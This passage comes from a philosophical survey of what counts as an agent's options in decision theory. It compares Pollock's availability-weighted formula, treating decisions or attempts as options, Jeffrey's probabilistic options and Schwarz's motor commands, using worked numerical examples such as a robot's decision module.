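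Some philosophers reject the starting point. McGinn, in *Trying*, holds that you can't try to do what you believe to be either impossible or inevitable. If so, an agent who thinks she has no alternative could act without trying, and her act would be missing from any list of tryings. This would hardly matter to decision theory, since she believes she has nothing to choose between. His claim about impossible acts matters more, because it would bring back the problem of the burned block. Holguín and Lederman concede that their main thesis would be false if such a limit existed, because someone who was sure that nobody can square a circle, but wrongly thought that one can try to do the impossible, could try to try to square a circle without trying to square it. The example of the wall seems to me a better guide to how we use the word "try", but a defender of decisions as options doesn't need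 to settle this.

### Effects of deciding that are not effects of acting

If an agent's options are decisions, the side effects of deciding count in evaluating them. Pollock imagines that if he decided to run for Congress, his wife would be angry and he would feel guilty. But if he actually ran, she might get excited about it and he might see that it was the right thing to do. He thinks it inappropriate to judge running by the effects of deciding to run.

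The natural reply is that he can't run without first deciding to. Suppose the anger and guilt from deciding are worth −5 to him and the campaign itself is worth 3. If he counts only the consequences of running, he should run, and he will end up 2 worse off than if he had dropped the idea. If the campaign is worth 20 instead, deciding to run is worth about 15, provided he is likely to go through with it. Evaluating the decision still takes the act into account, because the act is one of the decision's likely consequences.

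Hedden has a case in which it seems right to count the effects of deciding. You would rather stay at home than go to church tomorrow, but you believe that God punishes people who *decide* to stay away and spares those who forget or sleep through the alarm. Suppose a morning at home is worth 10, church 0 and God's punishment −100. You are also so forgetful that, if you stay at home, there is only a 5% chance that you will have decided to. "Stay at home" then scores 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, which beats going to church, but "decide to stay at home" scores 10 − 100 = −90. Hedden says, reasonably, that an act is no good to you if it looks good only on the assumption that you won't have decided on it. But the case doesn't show that options must be decisions, because a list of acts that included "stay at home on purpose" would also give the right answer.

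Attempts can also have value of their own. In an example from Holguín and Lederman, you are playing chess against a friend who has a 99% chance of winning. Your friend would be devastated to lose, or to notice that you weren't trying your hardest. You don't care who wins. It is sensible to try to win, even though you have no wish to succeed. A theory that considered only the value of winning would leave out your reason for trying.

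Pollock also objects that people often fail to carry out their decisions. He may decide to go to the grocery store this afternoon and never change his mind, but get distracted by one task after another and not go. The chance of this lowers the expected utility of deciding to go, but he doesn't think it bears on whether he should go.

A defender can insist that the agent's distractibility does bear on what he should decide. Suppose he could order a delivery now, but won't bother if he decides to go to the store. If he knows that he will probably get distracted and not go, he should order the delivery, just as the filmgoer should stay at home if a bus strike is likely. We may still think less of him for being so distractible. Hedden allows for this by criticizing the agent's lack of self-control and not a decision that sensibly takes it into account. Pollock's example does show that "Should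 I go?" and "Should I decide to go?" can have different answers, so a theory of decisions doesn't by itself answer every question we ask about acts.

### Doubts about what one can decide

The toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised in 1983, is an extreme example of how the two questions can differ. In Hedden's version, someone will offer you a drink in an hour that would make you ill for a while. You will receive a large sum of money if you decide *now* to drink it, whether or not you later do. Deciding to drink therefore looks like an excellent option, even though drinking would only make you ill. But you seem unable to decide to drink, because you know that when the hour is up you will already have the money or have missed it, and will then have every reason not to drink.

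This would be a counterexample if decisions were always available, but Hedden uses it as evidence for Bratman's account, on which you can't make a decision that you believe you won't carry out. Deciding to drink is therefore not one of your options, and the theory doesn't recommend it. Your own beliefs rule out the decision, so your mental twin can't make it either.

Elizabeth Anscombe thought that we can decide to do something even when we know we will not do it. For example, a prisoner on the way to interrogation can decide not to betray her comrades even though she knows that she will crack under torture. Hedden finds it somewhat implausible that there are no limits on what we can decide, but says that his theory would still hold if there were none. You could then decide to drink the toxin, and you ought to, since you would collect the money and would not have to drink the toxin afterwards.

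Addiction makes it harder to say which decisions an agent can make. Pollock passes on a question from Terry Connolly, who wondered whether an addict can literally decide to stop smoking or can only pay lip service to the decision. On Bratman's account, she can't decide to stop if she firmly believes that the decision wouldn't make her stop. But she may have no firm belief either way, or may misjudge what she believes. Isaacs and Levinstein's claim that agents are unreliable about their own credences applies fully here. Hedden says only that an agent will know which decisions she can make *insofar as* she knows her own mind.

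Requiring only that an agent believe she can perform an act doesn't handle cases where she believes it but isn't certain, and Hedden later gave the requirement up. According to Koon's *Options Must Be External* (2020), Hedden dropped it in a footnote to his 2015 book, *Reasons without Persons*, because he saw no way around the objection that decision theory can't accommodate an agent's uncertainty about what her options are. Koon illustrates the objection with someone who can walk a tightrope across a canyon and believes she can, but isn't certain. "Walk the tightrope" meets the belief requirement, but its expected utility leaves out the risk of falling, just as "ford the creek" left out the danger to Jane. She would therefore be open to criticism for staying where she is, even though that is obviously the sensible choice.

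Dropping the requirement weakens Hedden's view less than one might expect. In 2012 he acknowledged that it might be unnecessary, because the requirements of ability and of dependence on the agent's mind might be enough to single out decisions. The tightrope case isn't a problem for decisions either, since the expected utility of deciding to walk the tightrope includes the risk of a fall. Koon's main argument is that even the ability and dependence requirements can't both hold, because outside events can prevent a decision as well as an act.

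*Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, keeps a belief requirement but uses it to explain how people come to have a short list of things to choose from, not what they ought to choose. It defines options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents take to be feasible for themselves. Someone may be able to imagine becoming a doctor and yet never have it as an option, because her picture of herself makes it seem out of reach. Though the option would be a mental representation, it would represent an ordinary career rather than a decision. This definition can explain which choices she considers, but the problem for expected utility remains if she takes the tightrope to be feasible without being certain of it.

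The distortion in Schwarz's example of raising his arms can also arise when the options are decisions. Suppose the smoker dreads having lost her self-control and could decide to stop only if she hadn't lost it. Given that she decides to stop, the probability that she has lost it is zero. Deciding to stop is therefore rated more highly because she still has her self-control, even though the decision does nothing to bring that about.

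Mullen tries to repair the view without giving up decisions. In typical cases he counts as options only the decisions that an agent is *certain* she can make, which is a stricter test than the one Hedden gave up. Because her certainty could be misplaced, he weakens what decision theory requires of her to doing as much as she can of the best option. When she is unsure whether she can make a decision, as the smoker is, he replaces that decision on her list of options with a counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if something else were true. He admits that such an option is not much like an action.

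## Weighting an act by the probability that it is available

Treating decisions or attempts as options changes what an agent compares. Pollock's correction keeps the same options and changes how they are scored, so his filmgoer still chooses between the film and the book. An act's score must fall as the act becomes less likely to be available, and it must also account for whatever the agent would lose in a failed attempt. Pollock rejects several formulas before settling on one.

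### Discounts that give the wrong answer

An obvious formula multiplies the value of an act by the agent's chance of succeeding if she tries:

$$EV(A) \times P(A \mid \text{try } A)$$

EV stands for expected value, Pollock's name for ordinary expected utility. His counterexample is trying to move a boulder with a pry bar. You will tire yourself out, and may pull a back muscle, whether or not the boulder moves. Suppose moving it is worth 10 to you, the effort is worth −6, and you have a 50% chance of success. Moving the boulder has a value of 10 − 6 = 4, so the formula gives 4 × 0.5 = 2, and trying looks worthwhile. But the formula wrongly halves the harm of the effort along with the benefit. You would gain the 10 only half the time and lose the 6 every time, for an average loss of 1.

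The expected value of *trying* to move the boulder, $EV(\text{try } A)$, is −1, which is correct. The expected value of trying also gives the right result for the filmgoer's bus strike, since he can set out for the film whether or not the buses are running. But an agent may be unable even to try. In Pollock's example from a war game, a commander is considering an attack with an aeroplane, but the enemy may destroy it on the ground first, and then the commander can't attempt the attack. The value of trying is calculated on the assumption that the attempt takes place, and therefore that the plane has survived, so it is the same whether the plane's chance of surviving is 99% or 1%.

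It seems natural to multiply again, this time by the probability that the agent can try:

$$EV(\text{try } A) \times P(\text{can try } A)$$

Pollock rejects this formula too. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Act A would add $10 and is sure to succeed if you try it, but there is only a 50% chance that you can try it. Act B would add $1, and you can certainly do it. You should choose A, because an even chance of an extra $10 is better than a certain extra $1. But the formula favors B, because it weights the totals of $20 and $11, giving 20 × 0.5 = 10 for A and 11 × 1 = 11 for B. It discounts the guaranteed $10 as if you would lose it when A was unavailable.

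The formula can also favour an act that is almost certainly unavailable. Suppose you are about to lose $20. One act would reduce the loss to $10, but there is only a 1% chance that you can try it. Another would certainly reduce the loss to $15. The formula gives −10 × 0.01 = −0.1 for the first act and −15 for the second, so it ranks the first act higher. In ordinary decision theory, adding the same amount to every utility never changes which option is best. But when we multiply each utility by a probability that differs from act to act, the ranking depends on where we set the zero point of the utility scale.

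### Measuring from the null act

Pollock sets zero at the value of the null act, which is performing none of the listed alternatives. In the example with the guaranteed $10, the null act is worth $10, so A adds $10 and B adds $1. Weighting only these gains by the probability that each act is available gives A a score of 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and B a score of 1 × (11 − 10) = 1, which is the right order.

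However, subtracting the plain expected value of the null act isn't enough. Suppose you have no money and a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery whose prize is a single $20 bill. Consider the act of turning a $20 bill through 360 degrees in your hand, which makes you no richer or poorer. You can try it only if you have the bill, so the expected value of trying is $20, while the expected value of doing nothing is a tiny fraction of a cent. The difference of almost $20 comes entirely from having won the lottery, not from turning the bill.

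Discounting by one in a million makes this error negligible, but it matters when the chance is higher. If you had a 50% chance of winning, doing nothing would be worth $10, and turning the bill would score 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5, which would beat a sure way of earning $4.

Pollock removes the error by assuming that the agent can try the act on *both* sides of the subtraction. His final formula is

$$P(\text{can try } A) \times \big[EV(\text{try } A) - EV(\text{null act} \mid \text{can try } A)\big]$$

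In the lottery case, if you can try to turn the bill, you already have $20 whether or not you turn it, so the term in brackets is 20 − 20 = 0. Pollock calls the result of the whole formula the act's "expected utility", as distinct from its expected value.

Because of the same subtraction, Schwarz's dread of paralysis doesn't count in favour of raising his arms. If paralysis would prevent him even from trying, both terms in the bracket are calculated on the assumption that he isn't paralysed, so only the effort is left. With the earlier figures of a 1% chance of paralysis and −1 for the effort, raising his arms scores 0.99 × (−1 − 0) = −0.99, so he shouldn't raise them.

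### Trying an act if you can

Pollock admits that his formula looks ad hoc, since he built it to give the right answers. But he proves that it has a simple meaning. Instead of choosing A outright, an agent can adopt a conditional policy, which tells her to do A if some condition C holds and to do nothing otherwise. The policy's expected value is

$$EV(A \text{ if } C) = P(C)\,EV(A \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,EV(\text{null} \mid \neg C)$$

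We can split the value of simply doing nothing in the same way:

$$EV(\text{null}) = P(C)\,EV(\text{null} \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,EV(\text{null} \mid \neg C)$$

If C is false, the agent does nothing in either case, so the last terms are the same. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore gives

$$EV(A \text{ if } C) - EV(\text{null}) = P(C)\,\big[EV(A \mid C) - EV(\text{null} \mid C)\big]$$

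Let the act be "try A" and the condition be "you can try A". Anyone who tries A can try it, so the condition adds nothing to the first term in the bracket, and the right-hand side becomes Pollock's formula. The formula therefore measures how much better the policy "try A if you can" is than doing nothing. The value of doing nothing is the same for every act, so subtracting it doesn't affect the ranking, and Pollock's formula ranks acts exactly as expected value ranks the corresponding policies.

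We can put the policies for A and B into an ordinary decision table.

| | You can try A (probability 0.5) | You cannot try A (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try A if you can | $20 | $10 | $15 |
| Try B if you can | $11 | $11 | $11 |

The expected values are 15 and 11, each $10 more than the scores of 5 and 1 from Pollock's formula. The table has no blank cell, because the policy has an outcome even when A is unavailable. Whether you can try A is now a feature of the world, like the traffic, and affects only what happens if you adopt the policy, so doubt about which acts are available has become doubt about their effects.

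Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, revised the formula slightly to fit causal decision theory. In his version, an agent who supposes that she performs an act keeps the probabilities of earlier events fixed, because her act can't change the past. But being able to try may be evidence about the past. If the commander's plane is still there, earlier raids are more likely to have crippled the enemy's air force, so the attack is more likely to succeed.

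For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that earlier raids crippled the enemy. The plane is sure to survive if they did and has a 20% chance of surviving if they didn't, so its overall chance of survival is 60%. An attack has a 90% chance of success against a crippled enemy and a 30% chance otherwise. If the commander ignores the evidence from the plane's survival, he gives the attack a 60% chance of success. But if the plane has survived, the probability that the enemy is crippled rises to 5/6, and the attack's chance of success rises to 80%. The commander can attack only if the plane has survived, so Pollock thinks he should use the higher figure. In the causal version, the first term in the bracket is therefore $EV(\text{try } A \mid \text{can try } A)$.

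### When the act turns out to be unavailable

This rewriting requires the model to include an outcome for the case in which the act is unavailable. In Pollock's policies, the agent then does nothing, which is often unrealistic. Suppose that, besides A, you have an act C that would certainly add $6 to your guaranteed $10. Pollock's formula gives C a score of 6 and A a score of 5, so according to the formula you should choose C. But if you could find out in time that A was unavailable and still do C, your best plan would be to try A first. "Try A if you can, and otherwise do C" has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 16 = 18, compared with 16 for C alone. Pollock mentions policies with a fallback act, but he doesn't use them to define the value of an act.

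The null act causes more trouble when the agent is harmed because she was about to act. Mullen tests Pollock's theory on a hiker called Brenda, who is certain she can go home but has a credence of only 0.5 that she can decide to ford a creek. She thinks someone called Black may strike her down just as she is about to decide. Continuing her hike on the far side is worth 10, going home 0, and being struck down −50. She should obviously go home.

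Mullen thinks Pollock's policy gives the right result here. If Brenda can't try to ford the creek, she "does nothing" only in the sense that Black has struck her down. The policy of fording if she can is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20, well below the 0 for going home. But Pollock's formula also uses doing nothing as the baseline, and Brenda could do nothing by standing quietly on the bank, where Black would have no reason to strike her because she wouldn't be about to decide to ford. If standing there is also worth 0, fording scores 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5 and going home scores 0. The formula then ranks fording above going home, despite an even chance that Black is waiting for her.

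Another way of weighting by availability has the same flaw. Mullen considers an agent who is unsure which of two decision problems she faces, one where fording is an option and one where it isn't. She could multiply the ordinary expected utility of fording by her credence that it is an option. This also gives 10 × 0.5 = 5 and ignores the −50.

Mullen's main objection concerns a second hiker, who has a credence of 0.5 that she can decide to ford and 0.8 that she can decide to go home. Black might strike her down just before she makes either decision. The value of "go home if you can, and otherwise do nothing" depends on all the cases in which she does nothing and couldn't have gone home. These include some in which Black struck her down because she was about to ford, and those cases shouldn't affect the value of going home.

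If Black's attack is equally bad in both cases, this mistake needn't change the total. But suppose he would kill her if she were about to ford (−50) and only delay her if she were about to go home (−1). The policy of going home should then be worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. If she was about to ford in half the relevant cases, the −1 becomes an average of −25.5, and the policy scores −5.1. To avoid this, the model must include an outcome for setting about each act and finding it unavailable, and that outcome will not always be doing nothing.

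Most harms from failure don't raise this problem, because they come after the attempt has begun. Pollock imagines putting water on to boil for tea, then opening the cupboard and finding no tea. He can't go on, but he did try to make tea. He argues that an agent can try to carry out a simple sequence of steps if and only if she can try the first one. The wasted boiling is therefore a harm that results from trying, and the formula includes it in full.

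He also proves that, as long as the acts are not evidence about the relevant background facts, the score of such a plan is the sum of its steps' values, each weighted by the probability that the agent can try that step after trying the earlier ones. If boiling the water has a value of −1, the tea is worth 6 and there is a 70% chance of finding tea, the plan scores −1 + 0.7 × 6 = 3.2. The formula works well here because a tea-maker who finds no tea is left with hot water and no further harm.

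In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock kept the formula and proposed that agents with limited memory and computing power should choose plans instead of single acts. But Adam Morton points out in his review of the book that allowing for uncertainty about one's own abilities makes the reasoning more complicated than it is under the usual idealisation.

### Can the agent always adopt the policy?

The rewriting also requires that the policy itself is always available. If it isn't, assuming that the agent adopts it leaves out her doubt about whether she can, just as assuming that the filmgoer reaches the cinema leaves out the bus strike.

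It is easier to guarantee that an agent can comply with the policy than that she can perform the act. If she can try A, she complies by trying it, and if she can't, she complies by doing nothing. But this assumes that doing nothing is an option, which isn't always true. Suppose the law requires her to pay one of two fines. Paying either is worse than the null act of paying neither, so both payments have negative scores. Pollock stipulates that an act the agent certainly can't try scores 0, so an impossible third act would have the highest score. He says elsewhere that such an act shouldn't be a contender, which avoids this result. But an act with a one-in-a-million chance of being available could still have the highest score, just below 0. If it turned out to be unavailable, complying with the policy would mean paying neither fine, which she can't do.

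Complying with a policy is also different from adopting it. Someone who has never thought about A complies with "try A if you can" whenever A is unavailable. To choose the policy, an agent has to adopt it, which is a mental act much like deciding. The addicted smoker who may be unable to decide to stop may be equally unable to adopt the policy of stopping if she can. We could evaluate a further policy, "adopt the policy if you can", but then we would need to know whether she can adopt that one. Schwarz makes a similar point about an agent who suspects that something would prevent him from making a choice. If we tell him to *try* to choose, he may suspect that something would prevent him from trying.

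Mullen thinks Pollock was wrong to require certainty, because an option only needs to be evaluated correctly. This is a fair criticism of certainty as an end in itself, but it isn't an adequate defense of the policy. Doubt about whether the agent can adopt the policy can't lower a score that assumes she adopts it.

This may do little harm in practice. If the smoker would do nothing when unable to adopt the policy, we can account for that inability in the probability that she can try. For example, if she has a 60% chance of being able to adopt the policy and, having adopted it, a 50% chance of being able to try to stop, we can multiply the value of trying by 0.3 instead of 0.5. But if being unable to adopt it would have consequences of its own, as when Black strikes, the model must include them.

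### Do the usual axioms survive?

Most versions of decision theory, like Savage's, derive the rule of maximising expected utility from axioms about preferences, such as the requirement that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Pollock leaves open whether these axioms are still reasonable when the options are policies of the form "try A if you can".

Options in Jeffrey's theory are propositions, so the policy would have to be the proposition that either you can try A and do so, or you can't and do nothing. Suppose you are in Pollock's $10 case and think you will probably just sit there. You give yourself a 5% chance of trying A if you can and a 95% chance of doing nothing if you can't. Learning that the proposition is true would then lower your probability that you can try A from 0.5 to 0.05. By Jeffrey's formula, the proposition is worth 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.5,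 less than the 11 for B. Pollock gets 15 because he stipulates that the agent uses her unconditional probability of being able to try, so a policy in his sense isn't just another of Jeffrey's propositions.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), a later paper that treats options as computer programs, goes further towards an answer. Its agent chooses among programs built from simple choices by the rule "if *t* then *a* else *b*", where *t* is a test. "If you can try A, then try A, else do nothing" has this form. The paper proves representation theorems analogous to Savage's for such programs, so the conditional form of Pollock's policies is no obstacle to a theory of this kind.

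But in the main version of this framework, every simple choice must have a definite outcome in every state, so "try A" must have an outcome even in states where nobody can try A. This doesn't affect Pollock's policy, which never includes A in those states. It is still a problem because the agent must also rank the program of trying A without testing whether she can, much as a Savage agent must rank acts that nobody could perform.

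*Language-based Decisions* (2021) starts from descriptions instead, with actions of the form "if ψ then do(φ)", where ψ describes the circumstances and φ what the action makes true. Such a description doesn't settle what else becomes true along with φ, so the theorem requires the agent to decide which state would result from do(φ) in each state she might be in. In *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) extend the framework from single steps to sequences and prove a similar theorem. Their construction includes a "selection function", which represents how the agent fills in a coarse description.

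These theorems show what follows from certain constraints on preferences, but they leave open whether the constraints are reasonable when an act may be impossible, so they don't settle Pollock's question. For example, an agent with "do(I am at the cinema)" on her list must still decide what would result from it during a bus strike. If she says that she would be at the cinema, she is again assuming that she can't fail.

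### Choosing probabilities instead of an act

In 1965 and 1968, Jeffrey proposed a different way of building doubt into an option, which Schwarz describes as largely forgotten. It grew out of a problem about learning from experience. Bayesians traditionally assumed that such learning makes you certain of some proposition, but a glance at a cloudy sky doesn't make you *certain* that it is cloudy, since you could be hallucinating. Jeffrey suggested that the glance changes your probabilities for several propositions at once, perhaps to 0.95 for "it is cloudy" and 0.05 for "it is not". You then adjust your other beliefs to fit. This rule, now called Jeffrey conditionalisation, is a standard part of Bayesian theory.

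He thought choices could work the same way. An agent's choice sets probabilities $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for a list of propositions $X_1, \dots, X_n$, exactly one of which must be true, instead of making her certain of one of them. The option is this whole set of probabilities, not any one of the propositions. The country walker's decision to eat a berry is a kind of gamble on what she will end up doing. She may give some probability to eating a blueberry, some to eating a poisonous tutsan berry, and a little to being struck by lightning before she eats anything.

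This avoids the demand that an agent be certain of what she can do, because failure is already part of the option. It does require a new definition of expected utility, since the usual one conditions on a proposition and the option no longer is one. A natural candidate is

$$EV(\text{option}) = \sum_i x_i\, EV(X_i)$$

In Pollock's $10 case, an option that gives probability 0.5 to trying A and 0.5 to doing nothing would be worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, which is the value of his policy, provided that each value also takes account of whether A is available. The propositions must also be specific enough to include everything the choice affects. If you strain your back trying and failing to move the boulder, "the boulder stays put" is too coarse, because it covers both failing to move it and leaving it alone.

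Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about this model, but he objects that nothing in it determines the probabilities. In his example, a robot's decision module can send a signal that normally moves the robot to the left. A glass wall may be in the way, or the floor may be slippery. Given how likely the robot thinks these obstacles are, its option is to move left with probability 0.8 and stay where it is with probability 0.2. If it then learns that the floor is probably slippery, the probabilities might change to 0.5 each. The robot would then have a different option, although it could still send only the same signal. Schwarz asks how the decision module is supposed to work out which gambles it can choose.

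Its designers could program in a rule. Suppose the robot always moves when there is no wall and the floor is dry, moves half the time when there is no wall and the floor is slippery, and never moves when there is a wall. The probability of moving left is then

$$P(\text{no wall, dry}) + 0.5 \times P(\text{no wall, slippery})$$

If the robot's credences are 0.7 for no wall and a dry floor, 0.2 for no wall and a slippery floor, and 0.1 for a wall, the rule gives 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Schwarz grants that the rule gets this example right but finds it too inflexible. With this rule, the robot can respond to news about the floor, but it can't discover that its wheels slip less often than its designers thought, or that a thick carpet also stops it. It needs to learn for itself when the signal is likely to work.

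To learn this, the robot must connect what it selected with what happened next, so it needs a way to represent what it selected. Jeffrey's gambles can't represent this, because they are the probabilities that the robot is trying to work out. The objection applies less to Pollock's formula, which keeps "try A" as something the agent can condition her beliefs on, and she can learn from experience both how often she is able to try and how often she succeeds.

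## Treating motor commands as always available

With Jeffrey's gambles, the robot has no record of what it selected. Schwarz provides this record by adding a new kind of item to the robot's list of options, with an item for each output its decision process can select, whatever movement follows. He also argues that a robot with such a list would gain little from being uncertain about what is on it.

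### A robot and its wires

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz asks how we would design a robot. The robot has a central processor, a database of its goals and information about the world, and wires from the processor to its wheels and limbs. The current in each wire controls how the wheels and limbs move. The designers need an algorithm that uses the database to determine which signal to send down which wire.

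The simplest approach is to find out what movement each signal causes and build that knowledge into the robot. Suppose a current in the red wire normally raises the left arm. The processor could then send that current whenever the database indicates that raising the left arm would help the robot reach its goals. This works well as long as the current always raises the arm. But if the robot is next to a wall, the same current presses the arm against the wall, which could be a good idea or a terrible one. Similarly, a signal to the wheels might speed the robot up, keep it at the same pace or slow it down, depending on the slope of the floor and the wind, which the robot may not know.

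Schwarz's better design adds primitive elements X1, X2, X3 and so on, which he calls motor commands, to the database and the decision algorithm. Each corresponds to one signal, so choosing X2, for example, normally sends the current down the red wire. The robot chooses only among these elements. Its database also contains beliefs about what is likely to follow each one. For example, X1 normally moves the robot forward, and X2 normally raises its left arm, but if something is in the way, the arm pushes against it. The designers could program in these beliefs, but it is better to let the robot learn them. Schwarz thinks engineers build real robots in roughly this way, and he suspects that evolution built us in roughly this way too.

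### Why X2 doesn't describe an act

X2 can't mean "I raise my left arm", because the robot can choose X2 when a wall is pinning its arm. It can't mean "I press against the wall" either, since there is usually no wall. Schwarz also rejects "I send current down the red wire", though it is a better guess. The robot may know nothing about its wiring, and if its battery is low it may choose X2 without any current flowing. An engineer might also replace the red wire with an optical cable overnight. The robot would never again send current down the red wire, but X2 would still raise its arm, and the robot wouldn't need to revise any of its beliefs about what X2 does.

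Schwarz concludes that X2's function is to connect the robot's information and goals to its motor system, and that it doesn't describe anything. This makes it awkward to advise the robot, because "X2" means nothing to us. We can say that the robot should choose whichever command it expects to raise its arm or, for short, that it should "try" to raise its arm. Used this way, "try" doesn't name a special inner act. Schwarz disagrees here with Holguín and Lederman, who hold that trying is something people really do, often intentionally.

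*Objects of Choice* gives the formal version. Suppose the robot distinguishes four states of its surroundings, because there may or may not be a wall and the floor may be dry or slippery. If it has three commands, there are 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of a state and a command, and the robot assigns probabilities to all of them. Choosing a command therefore never rules out a state, which is what Schwarz means when he calls the commands logically independent of ordinary propositions. The commands can't also be *probabilistically* independent of those propositions, or the robot would have no reason to prefer one command to another. The robot can then calculate the expected utility $EU(X_i)$ of each command $X_i$ with Jeffrey's formula. Schwarz assumes that the robot values only what the commands lead to, not the commands themselves.

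Schwarz is willing to stop calling the new elements propositions if someone objects that we can't just invent propositions when we need them. He only requires that the agent's probability function can assign numbers to these elements, and that we can explain how those numbers change and how they affect what the agent does.

The new elements resolve the conflict among his conditions on options. Those conditions required descriptions weak enough for the agent to be certain of, but strong enough to tell all her possible acts apart. The marksman can now have thousands of commands, one for each combination of torques in his joints. The commands exclude one another, but none entails anything about his joints or his rifle. When he chooses one, he becomes certain of that command and of nothing else about the world. If we offer him a prize for one exact combination of torques, he doesn't know which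 command would produce it, so we no longer have to call him irrational for missing the prize.

The fear of paralysis is also no longer a reason to raise one's arms, because someone who is paralysed can still choose the command that would normally raise them. The Ability condition holds by design unless something blocks the choice itself, because each command corresponds to an output the agent can produce.

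Motor commands can also help fill a gap in Savage's theory, which ranks every function from states to outcomes without identifying the ones an agent can choose. Suppose the country walker is certain that a particular command would lead to eating a blueberry if the berry is a blueberry, to eating a poisonous berry if it is a tutsan berry, and to nothing much if she is a brain in a vat. This assignment of outcomes to states is one of Savage's functions, and we can construct her other options from her other commands in the same way. Schwarz admits that this answer is incomplete, because we still have to find states in which she is certain what each command would do.

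### A worked example

Suppose the robot has a command that normally moves it to the left. It thinks there is a 10% chance that a glass wall is in the way and, independently, a 20% chance that the floor is slippery. It never gets through a wall. If there is no wall, it always moves on a dry floor and moves half the time on a slippery one. The probability that it moves left, given the command, is

$$0.9 \times (0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.81$$

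If it then learns that the floor is definitely slippery, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Suppose moving left is worth 10, slipping and staying in place 0, and hitting the wall −20. The robot also has a command for rolling backwards, which is certain to work and worth 4.

| What the robot has learned | Moves left | Slips and stays | Hits the wall | Expected utility of the "left" command | Best command |
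|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 6.1 | left |
| The floor is slippery | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2.5 | back |
| The floor is dry | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 7 | left |
| There is a wall | 0 | 0 | 1 | −20 | back |

The robot compares the same two commands in every row. Even when it is sure there is a wall, "left" remains an option, and its score reflects what would happen if the robot issued it. If the option were "move left" instead, it would score 10 in each of the first three rows, because a robot that successfully moves left doesn't hit the wall.

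Jeffrey's gambles follow from this calculation. In the first row, the robot can choose a gamble that moves it left with probability 0.81 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.19. On Schwarz's model, these numbers are the robot's probabilities for these outcomes given the command, and they change whenever its beliefs about walls and floors change.

The robot can also learn from a failed command, because it knows which command it chose. If it notices only that it hasn't moved, its credence in a wall should rise from 0.10 to 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53.

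### The argument for a fixed list

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz considers whether the robot should also be able to doubt that a command is available. His reasoning amounts to this argument:

1. A command could seem to be unavailable because something outside the decision process stops it from having its usual effect, because the robot is off, or because something would stop the robot from choosing it.
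2. An outside obstacle changes what follows from the command, so the robot can represent it as doubt about effects.
3. A robot that is off isn't choosing anything, so a robot that is choosing doesn't have to plan for being off.
4. If the robot suspects that something would block the choice itself, its suspicion gives it no usable guidance about what to choose.
5. The robot therefore has little use for a capacity to doubt which commands are available, and its designers can make it always certain of them.

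The conclusion is about good design. Schwarz isn't arguing that nobody could have such doubts, or that every command is in fact always available. The fourth premise rests on a regress, since if we told a robot to *try* to choose a command, it could doubt whether it can try. The second and third premises look safer, but both need care.

### Cut wires and flat batteries

Suppose an accident may have cut the wire to the robot's left arm. Raising the arm is worth 10, and sending the signal (X2) uses energy worth 1 whether or not the arm moves. If the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the wire is intact, X2 scores 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it is certain that the wire is cut, X2 scores −1, which is worse than doing nothing. In both cases the robot gets the right answer without doubting that it can choose X2.

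This assumes that the robot can still choose X2 when the wire is cut. In *Objects of Choice*, a reliable mechanism produces the corresponding signal whenever the agent chooses an option, but in the later paper, the robot can choose X2 even if a low battery prevents the signal. The later version makes the second premise easier to defend, because more of the possible failures count as effects of the choice. Choosing X2 might just be writing the number 2 in a register, and everything after that would be an effect.

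But something could also go wrong earlier. Suppose a software fault makes the processor crash whenever X2 gets the highest score. If the crash comes just after the robot chooses X2, it is a bad effect of X2, and the robot can learn to give X2 a lower score. If it comes just before, the robot never chooses X2, and the second premise doesn't apply. The two faults may look identical from outside. The argument therefore depends heavily on where we draw the line between a choice and its effects, and designers have good reason to draw it as early as they can.

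The third premise is right about a robot that is already off. Even if the robot insisted on counting that possibility, it would make no difference. Let $q$ be the probability that it is off and $u$ the value of being off. Each command then scores

$$(1-q)\,EU(X_i \mid \text{on}) + q\,u$$

Since $q$ and $u$ are the same for every command, the ranking doesn't change as long as $q$ is less than 1.

A robot must still plan for being off *later*, especially if its choice could cause this. Suppose raising the arm is worth 5 but draws so much current that there is a 20% chance of draining the battery, which would be worth −40. The expected value of X2 is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−40) = −4, so the robot should keep its arm down. Draining the battery is an effect of X2, so the second premise covers it. The third premise applies only to being off at the moment of choice.

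Neither premise deals with wasted time. If an accident has cut 60 of the robot's 100 wires, a robot that scores every command spends most of its effort on commands that do nothing. It will still find the best command if it has time to finish. It could save effort by skipping commands that it expects to have no effect, but even a command with a 5% chance of working is worth 5 if success would be worth 100. An estimate of which commands still work may therefore help the robot decide what to evaluate, even if the final comparison doesn't need it. Schwarz's argument doesn't rule this out, since he is concerned with whether the robot needs the doubt to choose well.

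### Certainty about something that could be false

The Bayesian objection to being certain of anything that could have been false also applies when options are decisions, because a decision is a real event and you could have been unable to make it.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz replies that his agents aren't certain of any such fact. When the robot chooses X2, it becomes certain of X2, but X2 isn't a way the world might be, so this certainty doesn't rule out any possibility. He suggests we could reserve the word "credence" for ordinary claims about the world, in which case the robot's certainty about X2 isn't a credence.

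We can test the reply with a bet. Suppose someone offers to pay the robot a cent if there is current in the red wire and to destroy the robot if there isn't. After choosing X2, the robot may be 99.99% sure that there is current, but it should still refuse. An engineer could also check whether the database marks X2 as chosen, but "My database has marked X2 as chosen" is another ordinary claim, and the robot should be slightly uncertain about it too. Schwarz's model never requires the robot to bet everything on a claim that somebody could check.

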